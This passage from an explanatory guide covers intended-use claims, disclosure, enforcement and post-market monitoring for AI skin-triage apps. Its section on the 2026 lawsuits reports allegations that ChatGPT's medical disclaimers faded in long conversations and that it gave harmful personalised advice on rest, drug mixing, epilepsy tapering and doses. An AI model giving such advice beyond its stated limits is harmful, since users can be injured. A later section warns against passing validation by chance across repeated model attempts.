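| Population | "All skin tones" | Ages 18 to 75, with no limit by skin tone | Results for each band, with at least 59 urgent rashes and no misses, or 93 and one miss |
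| Input | Not stated | Three photos from a listed phone, plus fixed questions | Accuracy and share of rejected photos for each phone |
| Conditions | "Their skin" | New or worsening rashes | Test cases that match the users' disease mix, plus extra cases of each dangerous rash |
| Output | "Check and understand" | One of three levels of urgency | Undertriage and overtriage, judged by clinicians who examined the patients |
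| Action | None | Home care, a doctor by a stated day, or emergency care | Follow-up on what users did |
| Exclusions | "Not a diagnosis" | Moles and other single spots; palms, soles and nails | Proof that the app recognises these photos and declines them, in every band |

The weak version fails the MHRA's rule of thumb because no trial could show that the app helps people "understand" their skin. Its wording also encourages people to photograph moles, because many will take a skin "check" to mean a check for cancer.

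The supported version doesn't mention skin tone, but a statement with no limit covers everyone, so it needs the same evidence as "all skin tones". The maker can publish the number of people tested in each skin-tone band next to the statement. It can also add a minimum, as the MHRA did in its diabetic eye example. For instance, the minimum could be that at least 95% of people in each band whose rash needs care within a day get urgent or emergency advice. An auditor can then check whether the app still meets that minimum.

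### What the user sees

Few users will read the intended-use statement. They will see an advert, a store listing, an opening screen and a result, and regulators will read all these together.

| Place | Wording or design that matches the statement | Wording or design that widens it |
|---|---|---|
| Search advert | Appears for "do I need a doctor for this rash" | Appears for "is my mole cancer" |
| Store listing | "How soon should you see a doctor about a rash? Adults 18 to 75. Not for moles." | "AI skin scanner" |
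| First screen | Asks the user's age, whose skin it is, and whether the problem is a rash or a single spot | A link to the terms of service |
| Result | "See a doctor within three days. The app has not identified the cause of your rash." | "Probably eczema" |
| Refusal | "This app doesn't assess single spots. Show this one to a doctor, even if it doesn't hurt." | "Photo not recognised. Try again." |

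A refusal screen with the message "Try again" would encourage a woman with a melanoma on her calf to retake the photo until the app misclassified the mark as a rash. The store listing should include "not for moles" in its first lines, since many people will not open the full description.

Vague listings make skin apps hard to tell apart. *Mobile Applications in Dermatology From 2013 to 2025* (Kamel, Ziogaite and colleagues, 2025) sorted 474 apps by their store descriptions. The largest group, "skin analysis" (101 apps), mixed tools that assess skin health from photos with tools that analyse complexion. Another 51 apps were for self-diagnosis or tracking. Someone searching for a "skin scanner" could easily end up with a beauty app, or use one to check a mole.

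Descriptions of real medical products can also mix precise claims with vague ones. HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* (2026) reports that DERM Zero, the smartphone version of DERM, works with 33 phones, a claim anyone can test. The article also says the app offers "dermatologist-level reassurance". To support that, the maker would need to know how many of the people the app reassured had cancer, in every group of users, including people with the darkest skin, for whom DERM's instructions advise caution. A company that supplies such a phrase to the press should hold it to the same standard as its label.

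### How claims drift

Claims usually widen through small changes that each look reasonable. Suppose the example app's maker adds a list of possible rashes, and the marketing team calls it a "skin check". People expect a check to tell them whether something is wrong, so a user who sees nothing alarming on the list may conclude that nothing is.

Next, a designer finds that users scroll past the list and decides to show only the top match. The maker's evidence no longer supports what the product shows, because the maker measured how often the right condition appeared anywhere on the list. In Dolphin and Knowles's small test, a model's list usually overlapped with the dermatologists' lists, but even the best model's first choice usually differed from theirs, so this design change can leave users with an answer that is usually wrong.

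The third change is a chat window. The maker intends it to explain the result, but users ask whether they can wait until Monday, and the language model answers. The terms of service still state that the app gives no medical advice. Christian Espinosa, who runs a medical device security consultancy, told TechInformed that such a disclaimer "will not save you" if the product behaves as though it is making clinical judgements. He recommends matching the claims, the screens and the model's behaviour to one intended use. He sells advice to device makers, but the FDA's approach to intended use supports his recommendation. Urgency advice is the example app's whole product, so its terms should repeat the intended use statement instead of disclaiming it.

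A claim can also drift when a maker borrows evidence from another product. Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026) reports that DERM+, also from Skin Analytics, had a sensitivity of 93.7% for melanoma on dermoscope images of suspicious spots. A phone app that quoted a figure like this would be relying on results from different images, and probably different patients, than its own.

One way to catch drift is to keep a register of every public claim, with the evidence behind it and the version of the app that produced the evidence. Nobody should be able to change a screen or an advert without checking the register.

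### What apps disclose now

Most skin cancer apps publish little that the public can check. The AI task force of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology (EADV), a professional body for skin specialists, reviewed 38 AI skin cancer apps on sale in Europe, as reported in Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Finds Major Safety and Transparency Gaps* (2026). The task force compared them with its own recommendations, set out in *Position statement of the EADV Artificial Intelligence (AI) Task Force* (Sangers, 2023).

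| What the app's public information covered | Share of the 38 apps | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 92% | 35 |
| Privacy | 87% | 33 |
| Consent for commercial use of data | 37% | 14 |
| Extent of clinical validation | 32% | 12 |
| Diverse skin tones in the training data | 21% | 8 |
| Comparable performance across patient groups and devices | 13% | 5 |
| Monitoring after clearance | 8% | 3 |

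No more than 18% addressed ways for users to report errors. According to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026), the reviewers' May 2026 search found 17 new skin cancer apps, and only one had a link to peer-reviewed evidence.

These figures cover only what makers disclose, and some may monitor their apps without saying so. Most developers did not answer the reviewers' requests for documents, so the reviewers relied on store descriptions and websites. Users have only the same public information, and an app that discloses its prices but not its accuracy gives them no basis for trusting a result. There is also little reason to assume that the missing evidence is good. Tanatarova cites a Northwestern Medicine study of ten AI apps that analyse photos for skin cancer, none of which met benchmarks for accurately identifying worrying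 spots.

### Enforcement against unsupported claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising whether or not the product is a medical device. In February 2015 it announced cases against the sellers of two apps, MelApp and Mole Detective. Users photographed a mole and entered some details, and the app rated the mole's melanoma risk as low, medium or high. The FTC alleged that the sellers lacked adequate evidence that the apps could assess that risk accurately, including at an early stage.

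MelApp's seller and the first sellers of Mole Detective settled, agreeing not to claim that a device could detect or diagnose melanoma unless human clinical testing supported the claim. The FTC won an order against Mole Detective's later sellers that August. The payments in the first settlements were small ($17,963 and $3,930), so the lasting penalty was the restriction on future claims. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented, arguing that overly strict evidence requirements could hold back useful health apps whose makers are open about the limits. Her concern is fair for an app that reminds people to examine their moles, but less persuasive for one that rates a mole as low risk, because a user may cancel an appointment after seeing that rating.

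In the best-known later case, the FTC settled with Aura Labs in 2016 over an app the company had advertised as being as accurate as a blood pressure cuff. The FTC suspended the judgment of about $596,000 because the company could not pay.

The same reasoning would apply if the maker of the example app advertised a mole checker for "all skin tones" when its data included only nine cancers on dark skin.

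### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI over medical advice allege that ChatGPT went beyond the limits stated in its disclaimers. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

*Winters Complaint* (Tech Justice Law, 2026) gives the fullest account. Scott Winters says that when he asked about a numb thigh in October 2024, ChatGPT told him when to seek care and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. He alleges that such disclaimers became rarer as his conversations grew longer, and that by 2025 ChatGPT was offering him a treatment plan. He had dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure, and he says ChatGPT told him to rest in a recliner and to treat the problem as serious only after eight to ten more episodes. In July 2025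 he nearly died from blood clots in his lungs, which his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused.

Winters sued in July 2026, arguing among other claims that OpenAI failed to warn users adequately because the only label was a small notice that ChatGPT could make mistakes. He also says that OpenAI changed its usage policy in October 2025 to forbid users from seeking personalised medical advice without a licensed professional. About three months later, the company launched ChatGPT Health. The day after Winters sued, OpenAI began rolling out Health in ChatGPT, which lets American adults connect their medical records, and cautioned that ChatGPT can still get medical questions wrong (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Winters has asked the court to halt the feature until independent auditors verify that it is safe.

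If chatbot disclaimers do fade over long conversations, as alleged, short tests would miss the change. Reis and colleagues found advice to see a professional in nearly every chatbot answer, but they scored answers to individual questions. Chatbot makers need to test replies late in long conversations as well as first replies.

Other plaintiffs describe advice that was more specific still:

- The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, alleges that ChatGPT recommended a mixture of Xanax and kratom on the day he took it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* quotes the family's side as saying that OpenAI knew people used the chatbot as a "de facto medical triage system".
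- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that controlled her seizures, Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports.
- David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses before he was hospitalised with mental health problems, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026).

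Florida's suit is closer to the FTC's cases because it concerns marketing. The state alleges that OpenAI aggressively promoted ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Legislators may settle some of these questions before the courts do. Tanatarova reports that a draft bill in Utah would specify who, including developers, can be held liable when AI errors harm patients.

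The FTC cases and these lawsuits pose different risks for a small maker. A regulator can act on an advert before anyone has been hurt, while an injured user can sue over what the app did, whatever the advert promised. The example app's maker has to claim only what the evidence supports and make sure the app does nothing beyond those claims.

### How long a missed cancer takes to appear

After release, the maker needs to know whether the intended-use statement is still true, and waiting for reports of harm is a poor way to find out. Suppose some users photograph moles even though the statement excludes them, and the app mistakes some cancers for harmless rashes and advises home care. It makes this mistake three times as often on dark skin. The maker learns of only one case in five, because most people are diagnosed elsewhere and never report back.

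| In one year | Lightest band | Darkest band |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Users who photograph a single spot (10%) | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Skin cancers among those spots (1% and 0.1%) | 100 | 2.5 |
| Cancers mistaken for rashes (10% and 30%) | 10 | 0.75 |
| Cases the maker hears about (20%) | 2 | 0.15 |
| Average wait for the first report | 6 months | Nearly 7 years |

The number of years needed for a 95% chance of at least one report is about three divided by the yearly number of reports. That is 18 months for the lightest band and 20 years for the darkest. Meanwhile, the logs would contain two reports per 100,000 users in the lightest band and 0.6 in the darkest, so the group with the worse error rate would appear safer. The delay between a wrong answer and a diagnosis would add months to both waits.

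The maker can find the problem much sooner by measuring how often the app treats any single spot as a rash, an error that happens earlier and is more common. Every three months, reviewers look through random photos from each band until they have found 200 single spots. They have to sort the photos themselves because they are testing the app's labels. In the darkest band, this means looking at about 2,000 photos, which would take less than six hours at ten seconds each.

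Suppose the app misread 2% of spots in its release tests, or about four in 200. The maker could set the trigger at nine misreadings in a sample of 200. An app still at 2% would reach nine by chance in about 2% of samples, or roughly once every four years across three bands checked quarterly. An app that had slipped to 5% would reach it in about two-thirds of samples, and one at 30% would almost certainly be caught in the first quarter. When any band reaches the trigger, the app stops giving any user home-care advice until the maker has found the cause.

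### What to record

For each use, the maker should record the model version, phone, body site, chosen swatch, the output or refusal, and what the user planned to do. With the user's consent, it should also ask a month later whether they saw a doctor and what the doctor found. Three other numbers deserve their own triggers in each band:

- the share of users who get an answer, if it falls more than five points below the release tests;
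- the share of users the app sends home, if it rises without a change in who uses the app or what they report;
- the share of urgent cases at follow-up that the app had undertriaged, if it exceeds the limit the maker set before testing.

Few people will answer the follow-up question, since most Symptomate users skipped even a survey during their visit. The maker should report response rates by band and phone a random sample of those who did not reply. Without those calls, a group that never answers would look like a group with no problems.

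If even one user is found to have cancer after receiving home-care advice, someone should review the case at once, without waiting for a statistical trigger. They should also report it to the regulator where the law requires and check whether other users with similar photos received the same advice.

### Updating the model

An update can make a claim about an app false, especially if the app relies on another company's language model. The FDA lets makers agree some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews with the original application. According to TechInformed, the plan specifies the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and an assessment of their impact. Under a similar provision in the EU AI Act, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification.

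For the example app, a plan might allow the maker to retrain on new photos of rashes already covered, or to support another phone after testing it. It should not allow the maker to add moles, name diseases, widen the age range or let the chat window answer questions about urgency. Each of these would change the intended use and need a new statement with new evidence.

The plan also has to limit how many attempts the maker gets to pass the test. Suppose the maker trains ten models that each find exactly 95% of urgent rashes, tests each on 59 fresh cases and releases whichever one has no misses. The chance that at least one passes by luck is about 40%. Reusing the same cases is also a problem, because the developers gradually learn what is in them. The maker should name one candidate per update, compare it with the current model in every band, and replace part of the test set each year.

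Espinosa also recommends repeating tests of known bad outputs, releasing updates in stages and keeping the ability to roll them back. For the example app, the first stage should include enough people from the darkest band to reveal a fault. A random 5% of users over one month would include only about 100 people from that band, who would send perhaps ten photos of single spots. The maker could instead run the new model on all incoming photos from that band while users still see the current model's advice, and have clinicians review the cases where the two models disagree. Some people will keep an old version on their phones for years, so the maker needs to be able to switch off that version's advice remotely.
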